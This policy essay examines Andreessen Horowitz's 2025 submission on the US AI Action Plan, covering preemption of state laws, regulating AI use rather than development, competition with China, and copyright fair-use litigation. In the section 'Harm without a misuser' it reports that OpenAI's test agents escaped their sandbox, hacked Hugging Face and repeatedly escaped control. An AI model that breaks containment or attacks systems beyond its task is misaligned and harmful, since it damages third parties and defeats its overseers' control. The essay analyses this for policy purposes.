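# Andreessen Horowitz's March 2025 submission to the White House AI Action Plan

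## What the submission asked for and the future it assumed

In March 2025 the American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) sent the White House its proposals for a national AI plan. It asked for federal rather than state leadership on AI models, and for laws that punish harmful uses of AI instead of placing duties on the companies that build it. It also wanted legal protection for training models on copyrighted works, support for open-source models, and public money for computing and skills. The White House published the plan, "America's AI Action Plan", on 23 July 2025.

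The plan began with Executive Order 14179, which President Trump signed on 23 January 2025, three days after he revoked President Biden's order on safe and trustworthy AI. The new order gave three of his senior advisers 180 days to produce an action plan. On 6 February the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which led the work, issued a request for information, a notice that invites public comments before officials settle a policy. The government need not follow those comments. NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), named for the federal computing-research office that collected the replies, limited each respondent to one response of at most 15 pages, due by the end of 15 March. Respondents could write about almost any topic, including chips, energy, intellectual property, export controls and risks. The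 officials wanted to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" did not hamper private innovation, and they wrote that Biden's order had imposed burdens of that kind. The request was therefore already framed in terms that suited Andreessen Horowitz, which favoured lighter regulation.

Early reports, including a review by the law firm Mintz (2025) and PYMNTS's trade-press report *AI Regulations*, put the number of comments at 8,755. The official collection, NITRD's *Comments Received* (2025), holds 10,068, even after staff removed duplicates and replies that did not address the request. Few of these competed with a16z's submission for officials' attention. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, sorted the whole collection with AI tools for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). It found that 9,313 of the comments came from individuals, most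 of whom wrote a few negative lines, usually about copyright, and it picked out 721 papers from organisations as the ones likely to contain substantive policy ideas.

a16z had money at stake. In comments to the US Copyright Office, a16z (2023) described itself as an investor in start-ups that "both build and rely on" AI. In a later filing, a16z's *Accelerating the American Scientific Enterprise Through Innovation and Openness* (2025), it called itself a leading investor in startups and open-source AI developers. Lower compliance costs, fewer copyright suits and subsidised computing would all tend to raise the value of such holdings. A radio interviewer put the point to Matt Perault, the firm's head of AI policy, in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025): "You fund them, you benefit if they win." An interest of this kind does not refute an argument. It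 is a reason to check the firm's factual claims, and several of them are open to checking.

### The three pillars

Perault wrote the public summary of the submission with Jai Ramaswamy, the firm's chief legal and policy officer, and Collin McCune, its chief lobbyist in Washington according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (2026). The firm posted it on 14 March 2025, a day before the deadline. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, group the proposals under three "pillars":

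1. A policy framework built around American competitiveness, in which the federal government, and not the individual states, leads in promoting and regulating a national market for AI models.
2. Regulation of harms and not of model development. The authorities should enforce existing law on consumer protection, civil rights, antitrust and fraud, fill any gaps, and clarify that copyright law protects the training of models.
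3. Public investment in infrastructure and talent, including a National AI Competitiveness Institute that would give startups and researchers access to computing power, data and evaluation tools.

The submission gives open-source models one sentence, at the end of the third pillar. It makes one request on copyright and adds a line on its importance. It argues at greater length for federal leadership, though states would still police harmful conduct within their borders.

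These proportions are a poor guide to the full submission. The summary post is about a thousand words long, while the rules allowed 15 pages. Passages that PYMNTS quoted from the submission give copyright far more weight and take positions that a reader of the summary alone would hardly expect. a16z called access to training data "the most important factor in determining global AI leadership", complained of legacy media companies "waging war" over their data, and asked the Justice Department to take the developers' side in pending lawsuits.

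### The assumed trajectory

Ramaswamy and colleagues offer no forecast. Their recommendations nonetheless make sense only against some picture of where AI is heading, and it can be set out as five premises:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology like the computer. No law dictates how to build a computer, but the law does forbid using one to hurt somebody, and the same approach will do for AI.
2. The main danger is that the United States loses its lead, above all to China.
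3. Startups drive technical progress, as they have since Edison and Ford.
4. Heavy compliance duties favour large incumbents, because some startups have no lawyer on staff.
5. Harm comes from people who misuse AI, so punishing misuse is what protects the public.

The recommendations depend on these assumptions to different degrees. The proposal for an institute requires little more than the belief that startups matter and lack computing power. The case against regulating development depends heavily on the computer analogy and on the belief that harm comes from misuse. If a model could do serious damage that no user intended, punishing users would not prevent it, however much startups contribute to progress.

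The computer analogy also fits poorly with an essay on the Chinese model DeepSeek that Alex Rampell, a partner at a16z, published six weeks before the summary post. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People*, Rampell (2025) described AI models as flexible but unpredictable "black boxes" and expected AI to handle almost any human labour that involves information. The essay is not part of the submission, and Rampell reached the same deregulatory conclusion. But a technology that its makers cannot fully explain, and that can do most office work, is much less like a computer than the analogy requires.

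Ramaswamy and colleagues do not name any AI capability they expect or say when one might arrive, and they do not discuss AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. They come closest when they refer dismissively to requirements "based on speculative fear". Their post also omits most of what a16z told the White House about copyright, so the absence of these subjects from the post is only weak evidence that the submission left them out.

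Other respondents did raise them. OpenAI (2025) told the same officials that the American AI sector was approaching artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, opened with the "breakneck speed" of recent progress and predicted still greater capabilities within the presidential term. Even the International Center for Law & Economics (2025), a market-minded think tank, urged policymakers to settle whether their main concern was "autonomous system behavior", which it compared to the problems of automated high-frequency trading, or malicious people using AI to break existing laws. Andreessen Horowitz's summary post assumes an answer to that question without arguing for it.

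Andreessen Horowitz was typical of its industry in this respect. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025), a Harvard working paper on the comments, found little advocacy for safety in technology companies' submissions, with Anthropic the notable exception. It classed venture capital firms as strongly "accelerationist", its term for those who stress speed and competitiveness and often see regulation as a barrier. In *More on various AI action plans* (2025), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credited Google with taking a few catastrophic risks seriously, including chemical and biological weapons, but faulted it for going no further. a16z later widened its agenda with a nine-point plan, *A roadmap for federal AI legislation*. The plan includes protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks and a national standard for model transparency, neither of which is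 in the March 2025 summary.

The missing timeline also matters for the race with China. Ramaswamy and colleagues want the United States to "win the AI race" but do not say what winning would mean. The post's urgency fits a race in which some decisive capability is a year or two away. In that case, a three-month delay for safety testing could do harm, and a mistake made in haste could do more. But the post's legal philosophy fits a long commercial contest with no finish line, which the comparison with computers also implies, and in that kind of race the same three months matter much less.

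### Who counts as Little Tech

"Little Tech" is a16z's name for startups, as opposed to the large established platforms. Ramaswamy and colleagues claim that "all of the recent, cutting edge products in AI" came from startups and not from Big Tech incumbents. The obvious examples in March 2025 were OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Whether they support the claim depends on the definition of a startup, and the post sets no limit on size or funding. Carvão and colleagues, who reviewed a16z's submission by hand along with 44 others, put OpenAI and Anthropic in Big Tech with Google and Microsoft, though they admit that they drew the category broadly. Under that classification, the claim loses its best evidence. Even if both companies count as startups, "all" is too strong, because Rampell's own list of models on which smaller companies build their products includes Llama, made by Meta,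 an incumbent.

The argument assumes that the country depends on startups for the best AI, and that these startups are so small that a reporting requirement could put them out of business. OpenAI and Anthropic fit the first description but are too large for the second, and a company with five engineers and no lawyer is unlikely to be training frontier models. The post's only statistic is that investors funded more than 5,000 new AI startups in the United States between 2013 and 2023, which doesn't show which of them advanced the technology.

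The argument about compliance costs is better, and it would hold even if startups had invented nothing. Many of these costs are largely fixed, so a programme that costs $1 million a year takes half the budget of a company that spends $2 million but a thousandth of the budget of one that spends $1 billion. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, an essay published a month before the submission, Perault (2025) argued that a large platform may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers and can assign engineers to meet a new state law, while a startup must take engineers off its product. He repeated the point in *Little Tech, Big Challenges*, a Technology Policy Institute podcast, saying that complex rules do not cost every company equally.

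This argument is about who should bear a duty, and lawmakers can address it in ordinary ways, by exempting small developers or by attaching duties only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Rampell attacked Biden's order for relying on an "arbitrary threshold" of this sort. Lawmakers may set thresholds badly, and a successful startup will one day cross them, but a rule that applies only to the largest developers does not obviously favour them.

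### DeepSeek and the gap with China

The post's main evidence for the race is DeepSeek R1, which a Chinese company backed by a hedge fund released in January 2025. Rampell called it low-cost and high-performing but conceded that the money and chips behind it were hard to confirm. Its developers released it openly, so American companies could adopt it or copy its methods. All of this was fair evidence that the American lead was smaller than many had supposed.

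Ramaswamy and colleagues also conclude from R1 that "failing to prioritize competitiveness" may slow American development and let other nations catch up. R1 does not show that, and they name no American rule that had held back an American model. Rampell does blame Biden's order, which he says constrained computing power and discouraged open-source release, but he gives no example of a model that it delayed.

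Rampell's own figures suggest otherwise. By his count, China created 51,302 start-ups in 2018 and only about 260 in 2024. He blames regulatory overreach and a restrictive business climate, yet DeepSeek made its breakthrough at the end of that collapse. If the number of start-ups and the lightness of regulation decided the race, China should have been falling behind. Rampell's other explanation, the depth of Chinese mathematical talent, fits better. Oddly, the one Chinese policy that Ramaswamy and colleagues credit with a competitive advantage is government support for data-labelling jobs. A defender of the firm could reply that DeepSeek was an outsider, not one of China's technology giants. That is a fair point in favour of small companies, but it has little to do with how governments should regulate them.

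DeepSeek did not give rise to the firm's proposals either. Platformer's newsletter article *America crafts an AI action plan* observed that OpenAI and Meta both used DeepSeek to justify policies they had sought before it was well known. The same is true of a16z, at least on copyright, since it told the Copyright Office in October 2023 that it wanted AI to remain "lawful to create".

Later events supported the firm's worry about Chinese competition more than its explanation of the cause. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 came close to matching the best American models, according to an article in Lawfare, and the White House began to consider banning American businesses from using Chinese models. Biden's order had been revoked about eighteen months earlier. Removing the federal rules that the firm's partner had blamed did not restore a comfortable American lead, although state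 laws remained in force and it is impossible to know how those months would have gone under different rules.

The United States still has an advantage over China in computing power, which it no longer clearly has in AI models. American companies design the best chips, and export controls restrict their sale to China. But the American advantage in computing is not secure. *The Weakest Link*, Americans for Responsible Innovation's comparison of the two countries' inputs to AI, points to China's ability to expand computing quickly through central planning and state-directed energy development. A cheaper training method of the kind DeepSeek claimed only partly narrows the gap, because whoever has more chips can use it too.

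If America's advantage now lies in chips, export controls affect the race at least as directly as anything in the three pillars. OSTP had listed them among the topics it wanted advice on, and the Institute for Progress counted 194 recommendations about them in the comments, most of them for stronger or more effective controls. Ramaswamy and colleagues mention China repeatedly in their summary but make no recommendation on export controls.

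## Regulating harmful use, and limiting the role of the states

The submission's second pillar depends on a distinction between regulating use and regulating development. Regulating use means punishing harmful conduct carried out with AI, mostly under general laws such as those on fraud or civil rights. Regulating development means placing duties on the people who build a model, such as testing it, reporting on it or writing a safety plan, whether or not anyone has been harmed. In January 2025, the firm had already argued for regulating only use, in Perault's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*.

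### The argument for regulating use

Perault adds the internet to the historical comparison with computers. When Congress helped it spread in the 1990s, lawmakers put no duties on the developers of the internet's basic protocols, the shared rules by which machines exchange data, web pages and email. Liability fell on applications and their users. Likewise, someone who kills with a hammer is guilty of murder, but no legislature has a separate code for making hammers.

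This history is selective. The Federal Communications Commission has long required manufacturers to show, before they sell a computer, that it does not emit too much radio interference. The requirement is light and has hardly held the industry back, but it governs how computers are built, because a badly made one can disrupt the neighbours' reception without anyone misusing it.

Ramaswamy and colleagues then claim that existing law covers harms done with AI. "There are no exceptions in the law for AI," they write, and a defendant cannot escape liability by blaming the software. In February 2025 Perault cited a legal advisory in which California's Attorney General explained that the state's laws on unfair business practices and civil rights can protect consumers from misuse of AI. Twenty-one months later the Attorney General's office used the state's unfair-practices law against OpenAI.

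The third premise is the Little Tech argument that compliance costs burden small companies most. Perault adds that if only a few large companies can afford to build models, consumers will have fewer AI products to choose from.

Finally, a16z argues that duties on developers do not directly protect anyone. Perault gives the example that compliance rules for model developers do not change whether a criminal is liable for using AI to commit fraud or to share intimate images without consent. He concludes that legislators who want to protect consumers should pass laws that do so directly.

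Fraud suits this argument best. Suppose a man uses a chatbot to write messages that impersonate his victims' bank, and some of the victims send him money. A prosecutor has to prove that he deliberately lied to them and that they lost money because they believed him, but not how he wrote the messages. A law requiring the chatbot's developer to file a safety plan would add nothing to the charge.

It might still have reduced the number of victims. If AI lets one man write to a hundred times as many people, a state that keeps prosecuting the same share of frauds will have many more victims, and a model that refuses such requests would stop some of the messages before he sent them. The word "directly" therefore matters a good deal in the fourth premise. Perault does recognize that enforcement needs support, since prosecutors may need technical training and agencies may need to share information.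 Those proposals are sensible and would help with fraud whether or not development is regulated.

### Harm without a misuser

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. No customer had asked them to do this. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models "were told to hack" but were not told to break into another company's servers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests.

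According to OpenAI, nobody at the company meant its agents to attack Hugging Face, so this case has no equivalent of the man with the chatbot. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion would probably be a crime under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if a foreign state had carried it out intentionally. But the act punishes people who break into computers knowingly or on purpose, and the principle that "using AI is not a defense" doesn't help when nobody used the AI to carry out the attack.

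Authorities could nonetheless act under existing law. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office makes two main allegations. The first is that OpenAI deceived the public by falsely claiming that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The second is that OpenAI carelessly used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous, which made the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

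Other states also acted. Iowa's attorney general led a coalition of 15 states that demanded answers about the break-in, according to *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) issued a subpoena three weeks later. Florida had already sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's alleged dangers to the public. According to the marketing trade site PPC Land (2026), the state's claims include legal claims that predate chatbots, namely deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance.

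The lawsuits filed so far suggest that a16z was right that general law applies to AI, though no court has yet decided whether California's theory is sound. But the state's complaint is about development, since it accuses OpenAI of building and testing models without adequate safeguards. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports Attorney General Rob Bonta's argument that nobody may build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards, "whether it's a car or a toy." His comparison reverses the computer analogy. Under a general law of this kind, developers do have duties about how they build models, but they learn what those duties are only after the fact, when a judge rules.

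This may be worse for a startup than a statute, partly because a company without a lawyer can read a statute more easily than it can predict a nuisance verdict. Four days before California sued, four nonprofits used the same unfair-competition law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They want the court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They may well lose, but no reporting requirement that a16z has complained about would go nearly so far.

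It is also unclear whether the suits would prevent future harm. California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). It has named two OpenAI entities. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, which is too little to deter a leading AI company, or about $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions in the attack. Nobody can know in advance whether the court would use either method, so the potential penalty gives companies little guidance on how much to spend on containment.

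An injunction could do more. A judge might order OpenAI to monitor its tests continuously, but that order would bind only OpenAI and would come after the harm. OpenAI's spokesman objected that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the lawsuit, but it is also an argument for a rule that applies to all of them.

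Punishment after the fact also requires that somebody find out about the harm. In this case a law on AI development existed, but it failed. Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. According to KQED, the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. The law was weak by design. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier, stricter bill and signed this one only after its sponsors had softened it to overcome industry opposition. A defender of a16z could argue that the special AI law proved useless while the older general law was effective, but the failure of such a narrow reporting duty is little evidence of how a broader one would perform.

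### Aircraft and medicines

AI can also be compared to airliners and medicines, rather than to computers and hammers. An American manufacturer cannot put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified its design, and a drug company must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. The law also punishes negligence and fraud in both industries. Legislators added advance approval because the harm can be large and irreversible, because passengers and patients cannot judge the product for themselves, and because compensation does little for people who have died.

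In his February essay, Perault praises one part of this system, clinical trials, for producing "information that leads to healthier drug development". He compares them to regulatory sandboxes, which he supports and which let companies try out products under modified rules. Drug companies run clinical trials largely because they can't sell a drug without them.

a16z's best reply, which one can assemble from Perault's essays, is that a model is less like a medicine than like chemistry. A medicine has a stated purpose, so a regulator can ask whether it works and what it does to the patient. A general-purpose model has thousands of purposes, and a regulator who tried to approve it for all of them would either approve nothing or test it for very little. It makes more sense to regulate the medical device, the loan decision or the aircraft autopilot in which the model ends up, where the harm is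 specific and an expert agency often already exists. Approval in advance is also expensive, and would leave AI to the few companies that can pay for it.

The reply is persuasive for most ordinary harms. A bank that turns down black applicants breaks the law when it makes the lending decision, and a test of the underlying model might never have revealed the discrimination. But the reply depends on the danger appearing in an application. The Hugging Face attack involved no application, since OpenAI was only measuring what the models could do and had not released the more capable of them. A duty to contain and closely monitor dangerous tests would not require a regulator to approve every purpose of a model, and it could apply only to companies whose models can mount such an attack. Perault accepts new laws that address "evidence-based risk" and whose benefits exceed their costs. In March 2025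 his colleagues could still call the case for duties on developers speculative, but since July 2026 the case for at least this duty has been strong by Perault's own test.

### Federal rules for models, state rules for conduct

a16z's position on who should regulate AI follows partly from its position on what to regulate. Developers release a model once, for the whole country. If a handful of states set different rules for building it, Perault argues, companies may struggle to offer it across state lines, and the strictest large state may in effect legislate for the other 49. He asks readers to picture a phone whose messaging service changes whenever its owner crosses a border. He adds that models matter to national security and foreign relations, which are federal business, and that Texas and California did not set policy for the space race.

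He would therefore have Congress regulate the design, construction and performance of models, and leave the states their laws on crime, consumer protection, civil rights and antitrust, along with traditional subjects such as education and insurance. In a16z's *Who Regulates AI?*, a recorded conversation with Perault and Ramaswamy, Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, compared this division to the regulation of cars. Frazier said California may set its own speed limits, but there would be "nationwide chaos" if it could redesign the engine of every car. California's emission rules weaken the comparison. For decades the state set its own limits for new cars under federal waivers, and manufacturers complained about the cost but changed their engines to comply, while Americans kept buying cars.

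The line between regulating use and regulating development is also hard to draw in practice. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires companies that offer generative AI to disclose what data they trained it on. This could be seen as consumer protection, since Californians learn what is in a product they use, and states have long required labels. It could equally be seen as a rule on development, because it concerns how a company built its model, and because people outside California can read the disclosure too. Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in federal court, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

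California's suit against OpenAI is even harder to classify. The attorney general is enforcing a general consumer law against a company based in San Francisco, a job that a16z leaves to the states. But if he wins, a state judge may decide how OpenAI tests models that will be used nationwide. a16z cannot easily keep such cases out of state courts without also narrowing the general laws that it offers as the alternative to regulation.

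States are acting because Congress has not. Perault acknowledges in the conversation that state legislators feel a duty to step in, but he denies that federal inaction gives them more power. He is right, though they may not need more. As Ramaswamy explains in the same conversation, the federal government has only the powers that the Constitution lists, while states have a general power to regulate conduct within their borders, and for many AI companies that conduct includes building the models. Courts strike down state laws that burden interstate commerce too heavily. But in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bars the sale of pork from closely confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms were in other states. A state law on how companies make a product is not invalid merely because it affects producers elsewhere.

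a16z mentions more than 1,000 state bills in 2025, but that number is weaker evidence of a problem than the firm suggests. Frazier, who shares its worry, said that the vast majority were narrow and dealt with local matters that states ought to handle. The patchwork that threatens a national model market consists of far fewer laws, such as California's on frontier models. Still, a few strict laws in large states would be enough to cause the problem Perault describes.

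### From the moratorium to the bills of 2026

Congress can preempt, or override, state law by replacing state rules with federal ones or by temporarily forbidding the states to regulate. In February 2025 Perault mentioned the second as an option, a moratorium during which researchers could study the costs and benefits of regulation. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

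a16z had supported the moratorium, as Perault says in *Who Regulates AI?*. This sits awkwardly with the division of labour in the submission. The House text spared general laws, but it would have stopped states from enforcing many laws written specifically for AI, including laws about its use. Frazier's own example of a proper state law, on how doctors may use AI with patients, could have fallen under the ban.

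In December 2025 President Trump used an executive order to direct the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his advisers to draft legislation that would preempt those laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, however, and California's frontier AI law took effect three weeks later.

Congress returned to the subject in June 2026 with a different proposal, a House draft published by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page text would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, despite Trahan's involvement. A safety group quoted in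 Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By September, Senate negotiators wanted to go further. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would override state AI laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models before release. Barmann notes that a comprehensive bill was still before Congress in mid-November, even though OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive that month's elections, though she thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

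Supporters of preemption therefore now have to concede more to get it. In the summer of 2025 they offered nothing in return and lost an almost unanimous vote. A year later the serious proposals paired preemption with audits, a duty of care or a power to stop a release, all of which regulate development. Andreessen Horowitz had presented federal leadership and freedom from development rules as parts of one programme, but they are separate aims, and Congress may grant the first only if the firm gives up some of the second.

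### The later roadmap

a16z's own legislative roadmap, the nine-point plan that followed the submission, moves a little way in this direction. It keeps the old principle at the top of the list, to punish harmful uses of AI, and repeats the division between federal rules for models and state rules for conduct. It also says expressly that states should keep the power to hear tort claims, which are civil suits over injuries. The new material concerns transparency, catastrophic risks and children.

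a16z proposes that Congress consider requiring developers of base models to publish who built the model, when it was released, what period its training data covers, its intended uses, the kinds of input and output it handles, the languages it supports, and its licence terms. Less powerful models would be exempt, and no one would have to reveal trade secrets. This duty would apply to developers before any harm occurs, so it would regulate development in the sense the firm had opposed. It would be a very light duty, because most companies already publish these facts when they launch a model and the list does not include safety tests or incidents.

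On catastrophic risks, a16z proposes that a federal technical office test and benchmark what AI can do in areas such as chemical and biological attack, and study "the ability to evade human control". So a16z recognises a danger that does not depend on human misuse. It leaves this work to the government, though, and does not say that developers must submit their models for testing, contain them or report an escape. It also argues that AI creates no "net-new incremental risk" in cyberspace because it strengthens attackers and defenders alike. But the damage can grow even if both sides get stronger, particularly if many defenders are hospitals and small businesses that are slow to adopt new tools, and a16z itself expects AI to let many more people mount sophisticated attacks.

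The proposals on children depart most clearly from the approach of penalizing those who cause harm, because they require companies to prevent it. Companies would have to give parents controls, tell minors that they are talking to a machine, and prepare protocols for users who mention suicide. Andreessen Horowitz evidently thinks startups can meet these requirements.

Compared with the March 2025 summary, the roadmap changes a16z's premises more than its policy. a16z now accepts that some duties may apply before harm occurs, that powerful models may deserve different treatment from weak ones, and that AI might escape human control. If Congress had enacted the whole plan before July 2026, a federal office might have known more about what OpenAI's models could do, but OpenAI would have had no new obligation to keep them inside the test environment.

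## Copyright, open models and public computing

a16z wanted the government to stay out of most of model development, but on copyright it wanted the government to step in on the developers' side. Training a large model means copying an enormous number of texts, many of them under copyright, and by March 2025 authors and publishers had sued several developers for doing so without permission. According to PYMNTS, the firm asked the government to state that current copyright law allows training on protected works, which it hoped would prevent "needless" lawsuits. It also asked the Justice Department to file statements of interest in the pending cases. In such a statement, the department gives a court the government's view of a dispute to which the government is not a party.

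Neither step changes the law. Congress writes copyright law, judges interpret it, and a judge may disagree with the Justice Department. Andreessen Horowitz also assumed that the law already favored developers when it asked the government to "clarify" it, although a federal judge had ruled against an AI company on this point a month earlier. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University who also defends training as fair use, was more cautious. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (2025), he told the same officials that the government "must be ready to act" if the courts decided otherwise.

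In 2026, the government did both things a16z wanted. In March, the White House wrote in legislative recommendations that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". On 1 September, the Justice Department filed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026) in New York, where the New York Times, other publishers and book authors are suing OpenAI. It was apparently the government's first brief in any of the AI training cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026), and it is only advisory.

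### Three claims and four factors

These cases turn on fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. The Copyright Act tells judges to weigh four factors, and a16z's three claims match three of them:

1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Judges ask above all whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose and does not simply replace the original. a16z says that training is transformative.
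2. The nature of the copyrighted work. Novels get more protection than factual works. None of a16z's three claims addresses this factor.
3. The amount and substantiality of what the user copied. a16z says that training "uses no more data than necessary to train the models".
4. The effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value. a16z says that training "poses no risk to the market for the original work".

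Courts have been most receptive to the first claim. In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on large language models within two days of each other. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup called the training "transformative—spectacularly so", and in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria called Meta's use highly transformative. People buy a novel to read it, whereas a developer copies it so that a model can learn patterns of language and then edit emails or translate letters. By February 2026, the law firm Morrison Foerster, which has represented OpenAI, had written in its *AI Trends for 2026* that a judicial consensus was forming on this point.

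Thomson Reuters v. Ross had the opposite outcome. Ross Intelligence set out to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from judicial opinions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, drawing on thousands of headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters publishes on its Westlaw service. In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) revised his earlier ruling and decided for Thomson Reuters. He held that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use was not transformative because it took them to develop a competing research tool.

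The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld that decision on 29 September 2026, in the first appellate ruling on AI training. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that Ross's product did not generate new text. Rights holders hope the ruling will apply more broadly. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, thinks the court's reasoning threatens chatbot developers too. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges should not have treated the headnotes as copyrightable.

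Ross is both the best and the most awkward example for a firm that speaks for Little Tech. Ross, a small startup challenging a large incumbent, shut down in 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). a16z could fairly say that this is what copyright suits do to startups. But Ross lost because it copied a publisher's work to compete with that publisher. A startup that trains a specialised model on a medical or financial publisher's database would be in much the same position, whereas a large company that trains a general-purpose model can rely on the rulings by Alsup and Chhabria. On the rulings so far, the existing law that a16z wanted the government to affirm protects the large company better than the startup.

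The second claim, that training takes no more than necessary, is nearly circular. Developers copy whole works, and since more text usually makes a better model, they can call almost any amount necessary. The Justice Department makes a better version of the argument, saying that what matters is how much of the work reaches the public and that training by itself reveals nothing. Even Bibas decided this factor in Ross's favor, because Ross's users never saw the headnotes. The argument is weaker if a chatbot can reproduce its training text. The New York Times alleges that OpenAI's models can reproduce portions of its articles, and the government answers that a court should judge such outputs separately from training.

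### Harm to the market

a16z's third claim is the most doubtful, because it says that there is no risk at all. A model could hurt an author's market by reproducing her book, by depriving her of a licence fee for training, or by helping other people flood the shops with books that compete with hers. In Bartz, the authors did not allege that Anthropic's model had given the public copies of their books, and Alsup found no market harm of the kind that copyright law recognises. Bibas did count the potential market for training data against Ross.

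Chhabria was most concerned that a model trained on books could produce so many competing books that people would have less reason to write. He wrote that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders". Meta won anyway, because the thirteen authors who sued had barely raised the issue and offered no evidence of such harm. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, summarises the holding as "usually not fair use" and attributes Meta's win to the plaintiffs' "poor lawyering". Calling Kadrey a simple victory for developers is therefore misleading, though Chhabria's remarks about future cases do not bind other judges.

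In May 2025, the US Copyright Office published a report concluding that some AI training may qualify as fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. The Office also accepted that new works in the same genre could count as market harm, though it conceded that this was "uncharted territory". *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, a Houston Law Review article, emphasizes that concession and argues that this theory of market harm is unconstitutional.

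The Justice Department also rejects the theory. It argues that copyright protects an author's expression and not her genre, so only outputs that closely resemble a work can harm its market in the legal sense. It gives the example of Joan Didion, who as a teenager typed out Hemingway's stories to learn how his sentences worked. The department says that by Chhabria's logic, she would have owed Hemingway money for everything she later published. This is a serious argument about doctrine, but Chhabria's main concern was scale, and Didion could not write nearly as fast as a model can.

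The department is also more careful than a16z. It says that training does not hurt the market "in the relevant sense", and it allows that AI may reduce some writers' sales. a16z's statement that there is no risk may be legally correct, but it is implausible as a prediction about people who write for a living.

Williams (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, found that courts had not settled how copyright law applies to AI training as of 5 November. The OpenAI cases were then awaiting a decision by Judge Sidney Stein in New York.

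### Pirated copies and paid licences

Whether a developer obtained a book lawfully is a separate question from whether it may train on it. Anthropic had downloaded pirated books and kept them in a permanent library. Alsup held that the training was fair use but the library was not, and that Anthropic could lawfully scan printed books it had bought. Anthropic then paid authors $1.5 billion to settle, the largest known copyright payout in American history, according to The Law Reporters' *AI Copyright Battles Enter Pivotal Year as US Courts Weigh ‘Fair Use’*. An official statement that training is lawful would not have reduced that payment, because Alsup had already ruled for Anthropic on training.

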